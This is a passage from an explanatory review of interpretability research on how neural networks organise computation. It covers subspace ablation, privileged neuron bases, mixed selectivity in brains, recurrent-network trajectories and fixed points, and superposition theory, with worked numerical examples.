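Retrieval has another weakness, because nearest neighbours depend on whichever property has the largest effect on distance. A content subspace could still contain plenty of information about style, but on a scale too small to affect which images are closest. A general linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others, so part of Swin's improvement from 7.2 to 16.1 may come from rescaling. Rotation preserves all distances across the full space, so the orthogonal results are easier to interpret. In the language test, paraphrases often share words, so matching words could be mistaken for matching meaning.

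Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, avoided much of this with a simpler method. To isolate the meaning of an English sentence in the language model DeepSeek-V3, they averaged the model's activations for its translations into six other languages. To isolate its syntax, they averaged over other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. They then removed the average $S$ from the sentence's own activations $X$ by subtracting the part of $X$ that lies along it:

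$$X-\frac{X\cdot S}{|S|^2}\,S.$$

This method uses no trained map, and translations share far fewer words than paraphrases do. Removing the meaning average left the similarity between sentences with matching syntax almost unchanged. Removing the syntax average had a larger effect on the similarity between sentences with matching meaning, so the two kinds of information are only partly separable. The controls were also imperfect, because subtracting the average for the wrong syntax had a strong effect in some middle layers. Like the study by Saha and colleagues, this one measured similarity between activations, not behaviour.

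However, subspaces in language models can be tested behaviourally. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studied how a model tracks the number of characters in a line to predict when to start a new one. The researchers averaged the activations for each character count, found the main directions along which these averages vary, and set the activity along them to zero in one early layer. Predictions became much worse when the next token was a line break but changed little otherwise, which is half of a double dissociation. Changing the activity in a six-dimensional subspace was also enough to alter where the model broke the line.

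### Could the map create the separation it finds?

For a layer of 256 units, $Q$ has 65,536 entries, so it might be able to find two separate modules in almost anything. Sufficiently flexible maps do have this problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, some non-linear map can match any network to any algorithm for the task it solves. In its experiments, non-linear maps aligned even untrained language models perfectly with an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence about two people. Swapping the mapped variable between inputs changed the output just as the algorithm predicted, although the models couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to this only in the fully trained model.

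That is a good reason to restrict $Q$ to linear maps, but it doesn't prove that linear maps are safe. Saha and colleagues ran several controls:

- They replaced each learned map in the motion-and-colour networks with 100 random maps that stretch space by the same amounts in different directions. The average index fell from 0.26 to 0.0009.
- They trained new maps after shuffling the correct answers, which gave an index of 0.01. Shuffling the content and style labels for Swin likewise brought both ratios down to about 1.
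- They tried to separate the exact content of an image of a handwritten digit from the digit's category. This should be impossible, since the content determines the category, and the method duly failed.
- They tried pairs of tasks that share a computation, such as DM1 and a version with a delay between the stimuli. Even with the most favourable settings, no such pair scored above 0.052, compared with 0.704 for Anti and DM1.

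The task pairs are the most convincing control, because the network performs both tasks and the map has real information to use. Random maps are a weak control because a small random subspace is unlikely to contain much that either task needs, and shuffled answers give the map nothing consistent to learn. These two controls show that the method doesn't find modules in noise, but not that the network treats the modules as separate. All four controls use trained networks. An untrained network would be a useful addition, because its activity carries information about the input even though it has learned no computation.

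Some of the linear maps for Swin also had condition numbers of around 10,000. In the two-neuron example, that would mean the directions were about a hundredth of a degree apart. Saha and colleagues report that most maps had far lower condition numbers and that the separation didn't depend on the extreme ones.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show how a linear subspace can still mislead. They studied methods that learn which part of a model's state to copy from one input to another. On one benchmark, copying the learned part typically changed the output two to three times as much as copying the whole state. This can happen when the rest of the state changes the output in the opposite direction. For example, if the learned part changes the output by 3 and the rest changes it by −2, the whole state changes it by only 1. They traced most of the excess to training objectives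 that reward a larger effect.

Their results are about copying and don't carry over directly to ablation. The loss that Saha and colleagues used for the recurrent networks also rewards information in the subspaces rather than the effect of removing them. But their rule for choosing which version of a map to keep favours larger effects, so the effects may be somewhat inflated.

Ablation can also create an effect by activating a neuron that is normally inactive. Suppose neuron 1 has activation $x$ but later layers don't use it, while neuron 2 is always inactive but later layers would respond to it. Removing the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ changes the activations from $(x,0)$ to $(x/2,-x/2)$. Neuron 2's new activity could disrupt a task even though the network made no use of the diagonal. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the equivalent illusion for activation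 patching. To guard against it in the recurrent networks, one could copy a subspace's activity from another trial, check whether the network gives that trial's answer, and compare the effect with that of copying the whole state, as Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend.

### Neurons are more than arbitrary axes

In a purely linear network, it makes no difference which directions the neurons represent, because the next layer can undo any rotation, as *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) explains.

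An activation function between the rotation and its reversal prevents this. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are each either 1 or −1, and both neurons apply a ReLU. With one signal per neuron, the ReLU turns −1 into 0, and both signals remain readable. With the mixed arrangement, the results are different:

| $a$ | $b$ | Neuron 1, $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ after ReLU | Neuron 2, $(a-b)/\sqrt2$ after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
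| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A later layer can recover $b$ when $a$ is 1, but not when $a$ is −1, because the information about $b$ is gone. Two signals that were at right angles before the activation function interfere with each other after it. The network can avoid this by mixing the signals only after the activation function, by adding a constant that keeps both neurons positive, or by using tanh with small inputs, where tanh is almost linear.

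In real networks, the neurons' axes are special directions. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found that activity in image classifiers trained from different random starting points matched better neuron by neuron than after a random rotation of one network's axes. The match got steadily worse as the rotation increased. But *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) notes that activity may avoid these axes as well as cluster along them.

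Driscoll and colleagues suggest why positive units in particular encourage separation by neuron. They argue that computations which might interfere with each other need subspaces at right angles. The overlap between two patterns of activity $p$ and $q$ is $\sum_i p_iq_i$. If no activation can be negative, this sum is zero only when no unit is active in both patterns, so right angles require separate sets of units. The second two-neuron arrangement avoids this requirement because $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ includes a negative value. Positive units could produce a similar arrangement by varying around a high baseline, but Driscoll and colleagues penalised activity during training, which discourages a high baseline.

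Activation functions can also change the computation itself, so a tanh network is not just a softplus network with its modules rotated. Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, trained hundreds of recurrent networks on a similar motion-and-colour task and fitted small circuits to their activity. In the ReLU and sigmoid networks, whose units are never negative, the cue suppressed the signal that the network should ignore. In the tanh networks, the cue pushed the part of the circuit carrying this signal to the flat top of the tanh curve, where further input makes almost no difference. The two kinds of network also responded differently to stimuli stronger than those in training.

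The recurrent networks provide better evidence than Swin and Pythia that separate computations can share the same neurons. Every unit in the recurrent networks passes through tanh, and removing a subspace changed what the network could do. The Swin and Pythia tests used late-layer representations, whose coordinates probably don't each pass through an activation function. Elhage and colleagues usually reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates in a privileged basis, so they probably wouldn't call these coordinates neurons. As with the units that Ranka and colleagues scored, there was little reason to expect these coordinates to have separate roles, so the failure of unit-level modularity in Swin and Pythia is weaker evidence.

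## Can activity follow ordered trajectories when neurons respond to mixtures?

Finding a subspace for each computation reveals little about how the computation unfolds. Remembering a direction or adding up weak evidence takes many steps, so much of the organisation may be in how activity moves from one step to the next.

### Paths through activation space

A *trajectory* is the path activations follow through activation space as the network runs. In a recurrent network, each step along the path is a moment in time. For language models, *Chaos in reason* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of trajectory. One follows the newest token's activations at a fixed layer while the model writes, and the other follows a single token's activations up through the layers.

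A trajectory can be orderly in several ways. It may lead to a *fixed point*, a state that the network's update rule leaves unchanged. If $h_{t+1}=F(h_t,u)$ gives the next state from the current state $h_t$ and the input $u$, then $h^*$ is a fixed point when

$$F(h^*,u)=h^*.$$

A fixed point is an *attractor* if nearby states move towards it. A line of fixed points can store a quantity, such as the evidence gathered so far, because activity stays wherever the last input left it. Trajectories can also be orderly because different decisions produce paths that stay apart, or because several tasks reuse the same pattern of movement.

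Rotating activation space changes the mixture each neuron responds to but not the shape of the trajectories. An orderly trajectory is therefore not evidence for or against the neurons being monosemantic.

### How a mixture can help

Suppose a network handles two facts, $a$ and $b$, each either true (1) or false (0). A neuron mixes them *linearly* if its response is a weighted sum, so that $a$ has the same effect whatever $b$ is. It mixes them *nonlinearly* if the effect of $a$ depends on $b$. Neuroscientists call both kinds *mixed selectivity*. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes mixed selectivity, which concerns combinations of the variables in a task, from polysemanticity, which concerns unrelated properties.

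Only nonlinear mixing lets a simple readout compute the exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of the facts is true. A linear readout adds up weighted activations and answers "yes" if the total $w_a a+w_b b+c$ is positive. With one neuron for $a$ and one for $b$, it would need

$$c\le 0,\qquad w_a+c>0,\qquad w_b+c>0,\qquad w_a+w_b+c\le 0.$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_a+w_b+2c>0$. Since $c$ is not positive, $w_a+w_b+c$ must also be positive, which contradicts the last condition. Neurons that mix $a$ and $b$ linearly don't help, because a weighted sum of their responses is still a weighted sum of $a$ and $b$.

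A neuron that responds only when both facts are true has the activation $ab$, and the readout $a+b-2ab$ then gives the XOR exactly. The extra neuron need not be so clean. One with the response $n=a+b+ab$ fires for either fact and more strongly for both, and it works just as well:

| $a$ | $b$ | Mixed neuron $n$ | Readout $3a+3b-2n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
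| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The neurons for $a$ and $b$ place the four cases at the corners of a square. A straight line can separate the corners into 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no groupings, but not into XOR or its opposite. The mixed neuron adds a third dimension, and the corners no longer lie in a single plane, so a plane can separate them into all 16 groupings.

So a neuron can have mixed responses because they help the computation. Mixing isn't necessary, since a network could instead have one neuron for each combination of facts, but it would then need over a million neurons for just 20 facts.

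### Mixed neurons and correct choices

In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), Rigotti, Barak, Warden and colleagues looked for this benefit in the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in planning and decisions. They analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order. In one task the monkeys judged whether a later sequence matched, and in the other they reproduced the sequence with eye movements. The 12 possible sequences and two tasks made 24 conditions, and there are about 17 million ways to sort these into a "yes" group and a "no" group.

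Rigotti and colleagues estimated how many of these groupings a linear readout could make, a larger version of the test in the XOR example. Nonlinear mixing greatly increased the number. They could also decode an aspect of the task from the population after removing each neuron's own selectivity for it. When the monkeys made mistakes in reproducing a sequence, the activity still showed which pictures they had seen, but a linear readout could make far fewer groupings from it. The loss came from the nonlinear part of the neurons' responses.

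The recorded neurons alone did not reach the largest possible number of dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that reaching it required adding resampled neurons, which are artificial neurons based on the responses of real ones.

*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023) tested something closer to the XOR itself. Mice had to combine a remembered cue with a later one to work out which way to turn, and the rewarded direction was the XOR of the two. In the retrosplenial cortex, a region involved in navigation, each cell carried 86% less information about the XOR when the mice turned the wrong way, even though the cues were the same. The mice took about as long on these trials as on correct ones, so they probably hadn't just stopped paying attention. But neither study altered the neurons' activity, so we can't tell whether losing the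 mixed signal caused the mistakes.

### Choosing between motion and colour

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) studied trajectories directly in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*. Two monkeys watched moving coloured dots, and a cue told them whether to report the main direction of motion or the main colour. Single neurons responded to several things at once, including the cue, the motion, the colour and the monkey's upcoming choice.

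The researchers combined 388 single-neuron recordings with 1,014 that each picked up several neurons. They kept the 12 main directions of variation, then used regression to find four perpendicular axes, one each for choice, motion, colour and context. Plotted on these axes, the mixed responses formed orderly paths. Activity moved gradually along the choice axis as evidence accumulated, while the current motion and colour pushed it away from that axis in proportion to their strength. The researchers recorded most neurons in separate sessions, so each path is an average over many trials rather than the course of a single decision.

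The paths also showed that the brain does not simply filter out the irrelevant signal before it arrives. In one monkey, strong irrelevant motion moved activity further along the motion axis than moderate relevant motion did, yet the irrelevant motion barely affected the monkey's choice. The second monkey showed the same pattern for motion, but its colour results were unclear.

To find a possible mechanism, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a similar task, without fitting it to the brain recordings. Its trajectories resembled those recorded in the monkeys. With the dots switched off, the network had a line of attracting fixed points for each context. The researchers then gave it 1-millisecond pulses of motion or colour. At first, both relevant and irrelevant pulses moved activity along the line. As activity settled back onto the line, the network strengthened the effect of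 a relevant pulse and reversed that of an irrelevant one.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Let $x$ be the position along the line and $y$ the displacement to one side. A motion pulse adds 0.5 to $x$ and 1 to $y$, and a colour pulse adds 0.5 to $x$ and −1 to $y$. Afterwards, activity follows

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=-y,\qquad \frac{dx}{dt}=k\,y.$$

As $y$ shrinks to zero, it shifts $x$ by $k$ times its starting value. The context only has to change $k$:

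| Context | Motion pulse: $x$ at first, then finally | Colour pulse: $x$ at first, then finally |
|---|---|---|
| Motion, $k=0.5$ | 0.5, then 1 | 0.5, then 0 |
| Colour, $k=-0.5$ | 0.5, then 0 | 0.5, then 1 |

The final value of $x$ is the pulse's overlap with the direction $(1,k)$, which Mante and colleagues call the *selection vector*. In their network, this vector pointed along the relevant input and at right angles to the irrelevant one. This works even if no neuron represents $x$ or $y$ alone.

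### One network, fifteen tasks

Mante and colleagues' network learned one task with two contexts, whereas the recurrent networks of Driscoll and colleagues learned 15 tasks, with an input indicating the current one. For the several tasks that required remembering a direction on a circle, the networks learned a ring of fixed points, one for each direction. During the delay, the ring lay along directions of network activity that did not affect the output. When the signal to respond came, the ring rotated so that it affected the output.

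To test whether two tasks used the same ring, Driscoll and colleagues changed the input gradually from one task to the other, in steps of 5%, and followed the fixed points. If these moved smoothly and kept their stability, the tasks shared a *dynamical motif*, the researchers' term for a recurring pattern of activity that carries out one kind of computation. Responding towards a remembered direction and responding away from it used the same ring. Two tasks with less in common, an immediate response towards a stimulus and a delayed response away from it, had separate fixed points with a sudden jump between them. A jump doesn't prove that two motifs are separate, because a different way of changing the input might connect them smoothly.

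Driscoll and colleagues tested whether the motifs played a causal role by switching off clusters of units. Without the cluster active during delayed responses, the ring stopped rotating and the network could no longer answer properly. Disabling it impaired only tasks with a delayed response and barely changed how the network handled the stimulus beforehand.

The networks could also reuse motifs to learn new tasks. The researchers first trained a network on two tasks that together contained the motifs needed to respond away from a remembered direction. They then trained only the network's input for that new task, one weight per unit, and it learned the task about as quickly as networks already trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks without the motif for reversing a direction learned much more slowly or failed.

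The cluster experiments used a network with softplus units, which are mostly specialised, so they don't show that one can disable a motif separately when the units are mixed. For tanh networks, the best evidence of that kind is the subspace ablation by Saha and colleagues described earlier. But Driscoll and colleagues found shared motifs in every kind of network they tried, including tanh networks, so motifs don't require specialised units.

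No study appears to have measured trajectory order and neuron monosemanticity together. Driscoll and colleagues come closest, because they examined both motifs and unit specialisation. They measured a unit's specialisation as the share of task stages in which it varies by less than 15% of its maximum. This shows whether a unit varies in only a few stages, but not whether it represents one coherent feature. They also didn't score how orderly each network's trajectories were. Their comparison therefore shows only that order can exist with or without specialised units, which is weaker than either form of the paradox.

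Monkeys may also reuse parts of computations. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained monkeys to switch between three related tasks and found that the same neural subspaces represented the relevant information in more than one task.

### Orderly paths with different causes

The mechanism behind an orderly trajectory can't be inferred from the trajectory alone. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted models to monkeys' prefrontal activity and found two that explained it equally well. In one, the context changed how activity developed within the region, as in Mante and colleagues' network. In the other, it slightly changed the incoming signals. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity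 bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a network that solved the same kind of task without following a line of fixed points.

The same trajectory can come from different connections. *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (2026) constructs two networks with the same trajectory and the same eigenvalues, the numbers that describe how quickly activity grows or decays. One network has an extra connection from unit $y$ to unit $x$. Such a connection can go unnoticed if, for example, $y$ starts at zero and stays there, because $y$ has no effect on $x$ until something pushes it away from zero.

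The main path also doesn't show which neurons matter most. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found that a simple core of connections produced most of the movement in trained networks, but that accurate performance also needed weaker correction signals. The same neurons carried both, so a description of the main path alone would miss other computations in those neurons.

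### Trajectories in language models

In an ordinary transformer, a path through the layers can't have fixed points in the sense used above, because each layer applies a different rule with its own weights, but it can still have a recognisable shape. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) followed the 4,096 coordinates of Llama 3.1 8B's running total through 64 half-layers. Each coordinate's activation was strongly correlated with its value one step earlier, even in the first layers. They found this surprising because the running total has no privileged basis. But each step only adds to the existing total, so small additions should preserve continuity in any direction.

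They also plotted each coordinate's activation against its rate of change. The paths made 10.7 rotations on average, compared with about zero when the researchers shuffled the layers. Rotation is weak evidence of organised computation, though, because a quantity that goes up and down tends to circle in such a plot, moving right while its rate of change is positive and left while it is negative. Even random numbers should circle if one calculates their rates of change after shuffling. The near-zero result therefore suggests that the shuffle moved each activation together with its old rate of change, which would make the control too weak.

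*The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports that language models' reasoning paths oscillate instead of moving smoothly towards attractors. The oscillation was similar across subjects and model sizes, so the paper attributes it to the transformer's design rather than to the task.

Looped language models are closer to recurrent networks because they pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on 256 school maths problems. In three, each layer settled at its own fixed point, so every loop then took activity through the same cycle of states. Activity in the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. The attention patterns settled too, and each loop often repeated the stages of processing that an ordinary transformer goes through once.

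However, some of this order exists before any training. Blayney and colleagues found that networks with random weights also settled at fixed points under most of the designs they tested, provided that each loop received the original input again. Ignoring the nonlinear part, a loop updates the state $x$ using the input $e$ as

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Be.$$

This settles if the spectral radius of $A$, the factor by which differences eventually shrink or grow with each loop, is below 1. A factor of 0.5 would halve the remaining distance each time, leaving less than half a percent after eight loops. In three trained models for which this approximation is valid, the factor was between 0.45 and 0.52. A settled cycle may therefore reflect the design of the loop rather than an algorithm the model learned.

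It is also uncertain what the movement contributes. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) points out that an oscillation might help with the computation or might be a leftover that fades slowly after the rest of the activity has settled. Researchers could test this by damping the oscillation and checking whether the model's answers get worse.

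## Why would training pack many features into each neuron?

Orderly subspaces and trajectories are compatible with mixed neurons, but they don't explain why training mixes neurons. The usual explanation is superposition, which forces features to share dimensions. Mixing can also arise by accident in a layer with enough dimensions for every feature. This matters for the strong form of the paradox, because accidental mixing gives no reason to expect better circuits.

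### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a network small enough to work through by hand. Its input is a list $x$ of $n$ feature values. Each value is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ compresses the list into a layer $h$ with only $m$ dimensions, and the same matrix, transposed, tries to recover the original values:

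$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\text{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}h+b).$$

Column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $b$ is a list of biases. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance $I_i$:

$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x_i')^2 .$$

Substituting $h$ into the second formula gives the reading of feature $i$ before the ReLU as $\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)\,x_j+b_i$. Interference arises because every other feature $j$ that is present adds its value times its overlap with $i$.

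If five features in two dimensions have directions of length 1 that point to the corners of a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by $\cos 72°=0.31$. The other pairs are 144° apart and overlap by −0.81. The table gives the readings before the ReLU, without biases, when every feature present has the value 1.

| Present | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
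|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only one feature is present, the ReLU correctly sets the two large negative errors to zero, leaving only the small errors of 0.31. But when features 1 and 3 are both present, the code fails badly because feature 2, which is absent, has the strongest reading.

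Sharing therefore causes little error if features rarely occur together. For a rough comparison, suppose that each feature is either 0 or 1 and that all five matter equally. A network could instead devote its two dimensions to two of the features and always guess the average value of the other three. If each feature is present with probability $p$, that network's expected squared error is $3p(1-p)$. We can calculate the pentagon's error by working out the readings for every combination of features.

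| Chance that each feature is present | Error with two dedicated features | Error with the pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.030 | 0.010 |

A negative bias can improve the pentagon further. If the directions are 1.2 times as long and each bias is −0.45, a feature with value 1 is reconstructed as 1 and its neighbours as 0. Errors then occur only when two features are active at once, and the chance of that falls with the square of $p$. But weak features shrink. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.28, and anything below 0.31 becomes 0. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained ended up with a compromise, with a slight negative bias and slightly longer directions.

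The output ReLU is essential. Without it, the readings of −0.81 would count as errors, and a linear network does best by representing only the $m$ most important features. Even with the ReLU, training gave the two dimensions to the two most important of five features when the features were common. When they were rare and equally important, training produced the pentagon.

Whether a feature gets its own dimension, shares one, or is dropped during training depends on its importance as well as its rarity, and the transitions between these outcomes are sharp. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a related model by Scherlis and colleagues in which features of middling importance can share dimensions if their kurtosis exceeds exactly 3. For a feature $f$ with an average of zero, kurtosis is $\mathbb{E}[f^4]/\mathbb{E}[f^2]^2$. A feature that is either on or off exceeds this threshold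 if it is on less than about 21% or more than about 79% of the time. The threshold depends on that model's quadratic loss, so it may not apply to other networks.

Superposition can also have an orderly structure. In larger versions of their model, Elhage and colleagues found that features formed small groups, such as pairs, triangles and pentagons, with no interference between groups. Features that often occurred together had nearly perpendicular directions where there was room, while features that never occurred together often had opposite directions. If large networks do the same, this could explain why a polysemantic neuron responds to unrelated things such as cat faces and car fronts.

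### From storing features to computing with them

The pentagon doesn't yet explain mixed neurons. Its two-dimensional layer has no activation function and therefore no privileged basis, so its coordinates aren't neurons in the usual sense. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained networks with ReLU neurons in the middle to calculate the absolute value of each input. This task needs the ReLU, since

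$$|x|=\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x).$$

"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a small network trained to compute the absolute values of 100 features with only 40 neurons. Without sharing, each feature would need two neurons. Each neuron served a single feature when features were common, but neurons served several when features were rare enough, although the neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic. The feature-isolation model discussed earlier predicts the same division in large networks.

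Some of the sharing was lopsided. Suppose a neuron has input weights of 2 for feature A and −0.5 for feature B, and output weights of 0.5 for A and 2 for B. If B is −1, the neuron's activation is 0.5, which adds the correct 1 to B's output and only 0.25 to A's. If A is 1, the activation is 2, which adds the correct 1 to A's output but a false 4 to B's. A second neuron corrects this by inhibiting B's output whenever A is positive, and the output ReLU sets the resulting negative value to zero. The two neurons together compute a sensible result, even though the first looks badly mixed on its own.

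*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how far such sharing can go. The task is to compute the logical AND of every pair of $m$ on-or-off inputs. A single neuron can compute one AND as $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 inputs would need 499,500 neurons.

They instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with a bias of −1, so that it fires if at least two inputs in its subset are on. To read the AND of inputs 1 and 4, they average all the neurons connected to both. If there are 2,000 neurons and each connects to a random tenth of the 1,000 inputs, about 20 neurons connect to any given pair. When only inputs 1 and 4 are on, all 20 of their shared neurons fire and the average is 1. When only inputs 1 and 7 are on, just the two or so that also connect to input 7 fire, and the average is about 0.1,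 close to the correct 0. The ANDs can therefore be read from these averages, even though each neuron takes part in nearly 5,000 of them and has no clear meaning by itself.

This relies on few inputs being on at once. Hänni and colleagues proved that an untrained layer with random weights also represents all the ANDs if it is wide enough, so being able to read an AND from a layer is weak evidence that the network learned it or uses it.

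### How much can a layer compute?

Being able to read half a million ANDs isn't the same as using them. The next layer needs weights to pick out each AND it uses, and weights turn out to be the scarce resource. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit by counting. Suppose one design of network must be able to compute any chosen list of $m'$ ANDs, depending only on its weights. Specifying the list takes on the order of $m'\log m'$ bits. A network with $n$ neurons per layer has about $n^2$ weights per layer, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the number of layers is fixed,

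$$n^2\gtrsim m'\log m' .$$

A network with $n$ neurons can therefore compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ features, even if it is allowed some errors. It can store far more, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. Adler and Shavit also gave an explicit, error-free construction that needs about $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons to compute $m'$ features, which is close to the minimum. The construction assumes only a fixed number of inputs are on at once.

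Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extended the idea from logic gates to whole circuits. They wanted to fit many small networks, each with its own task, into one large network with too few neurons to give each small network a separate set. They miscalculated how errors build up over several layers, and a later post, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, corrected the calculation, using a slightly different design.

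In the corrected design, there are $T$ circuits, each $d$ neurons wide, inside a network with $D$ neurons per layer. Only $z$ circuits are active on any one input. The large network represents each circuit neuron by $S$ of its own neurons and averages them to read it. For any one circuit neuron, two circuits share at most one of these, so a single active circuit can disturb only a small part of another. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of circuits can reach about

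$$T_{\max}\approx\frac{D^2}{z^2d^2},$$

whereas giving every circuit its own neurons allows only $D/d$. As in Adler and Shavit's result, the limit grows with the number of weights rather than the number of neurons.

The main danger is noise passing through circuits that should be idle. An active circuit leaks a little signal into the idle circuits that share its neurons. The idle circuits' weights are still there, so in the next layer they can carry the leaked signal back into the active circuits. Without correction, errors would grow by a factor of about $\sqrt{Td/D}$ per layer, which is more than 1 whenever the circuits together need more space than is available.

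The flat part of the ReLU stops this. If the neurons of an idle circuit receive inputs a little below zero, a small leak isn't enough to activate them, and their output stays at exactly zero. Noise can then pass only through neurons that an active circuit is using. From the second layer on, the typical error in an active circuit at layer $l$ is about

$$\sqrt{(l-1)\,zT}\;\frac{d}{D}.$$

For example, a network of width 10,000 might hold 4,000 circuits of width 10, with three active at once. The error at layer 2 is about 0.11 on a signal of about 1. Without suppression, errors would double with every layer. If each circuit neuron has five copies, a circuit occupies 50 neurons per layer, or 0.5% of them. The average neuron then serves $TdS/D=20$ circuits.

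This design therefore has both concentrated circuits and neurons with mixed meanings. *Circuits in Superposition 2* argues that this should hold more widely, because any neuron that lets a circuit's signal through also lets noise through, so a circuit that used most of the network would be very noisy. In preliminary experiments, small one-layer networks learned to connect each circuit to just a few neurons only when the inputs included noise like the leaks from an earlier layer.

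The benefit may require very wide networks. *Rotations in Superposition* tested the corrected design by setting the weights by hand, and the design worked when $T(d/D)^2$ was below 0.004. Superposition also requires $T$ to exceed $D/d$. Together, these conditions require the network to be more than 250 times as wide as each circuit before sharing neurons has any benefit. A large language model could meet this condition for small circuits, but the networks in the test left little room for superposition.

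Hänni and colleagues control noise in a related way, by alternating layers that compute with layers that shrink the interference. They point to a possible sign of this in GPT-2, where small changes to a layer's activations barely affect the output, but they call it weak evidence. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites newer experimental reports of error correction for specific features in large language models.

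### A trained network that shares its neurons

Hand-built designs show what weights could do, but training may not find those weights. In 2025, Braun and colleagues proposed a test in which a network with 50 neurons must compute the ReLU of 100 rare features. Their network did better than it would have by handling half the features and ignoring the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. But Bhagat and colleagues traced the advantage to a shortcut connection that had mixed the inputs into the target outputs.

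Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the shortcut. Each of the 100 features was present 2% of the time, so on average two were present at once. When trained on squared error, the network learned 50 features perfectly and ignored the other 50. They then trained it on the fourth power of the error, which penalises a few large mistakes more heavily than many small ones, and it learned all 100 about equally well. On this measure, learning only half the features gave about 28 times as much error as learning all of them. Every exponent above 2 that they tried had the same effect.

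In the new solution, each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. The output weights roughly undo the input weights. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim copied one feature's activations onto a second feature's set of neurons, the strongest output was always the second feature. The outputs are all somewhat too small, because shrinking them limits leakage into the many absent features.

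So with the same features and the same number of neurons, the choice of loss can decide whether training mixes features within neurons. Language models don't train on the fourth power of an error, so this result may not carry over to large models. The task is also easier than the one the theory describes. *Compressed Computation* (2025) distinguishes working with features that are already in superposition from having too few neurons for the work, and the main version of this network has only the second problem. A version with overlapping input directions reached the same solution. But both versions have a single layer of neurons, so neither is exposed to noise returning from idle circuits, the largest source of error in the theory.

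### Mixed neurons without superposition

A layer without superposition can still have mixed neurons, as the earlier example of two rotated signals showed.

Some calculations also call for mixtures. A network can multiply two numbers by using

$$xy=\frac{(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2}{4}.$$

ReLU neurons that approximate the two squares respond to both $x$ and $y$, even though there are only two features and more than enough neurons to represent them separately. These mixed neurons are useful in the same way as the one that made XOR readable in the previous section.

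Features can also end up sharing a neuron by chance, because of the starting weights. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks with at least as many neurons as features. Before training, random weights can tie two features most strongly to the same neuron. Noise, or a penalty that encourages sparse activity, can then keep them together during training. Lecomte and colleagues call this *incidental polysemanticity*, and they showed it in simplified models and observed it in trained ones.

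Features may often share a neuron by chance, even in wide layers. Suppose each of 100 features is assigned to one of 1,000 neurons at random. There are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so about five pairs will share one on average. The layer would need many more than 4,950 neurons to make any sharing unlikely.

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* shows that training settings can greatly affect how many neurons become monosemantic. In its main task, a network with 1,024 neurons has to recover 512 features, each present 1/64 of the time, after they have been randomly compressed into 64 dimensions. Networks trained at different learning rates (the size of each training step) reached the same loss, but some had very few monosemantic neurons and others had hundreds. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic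 neuron each, and five had two.

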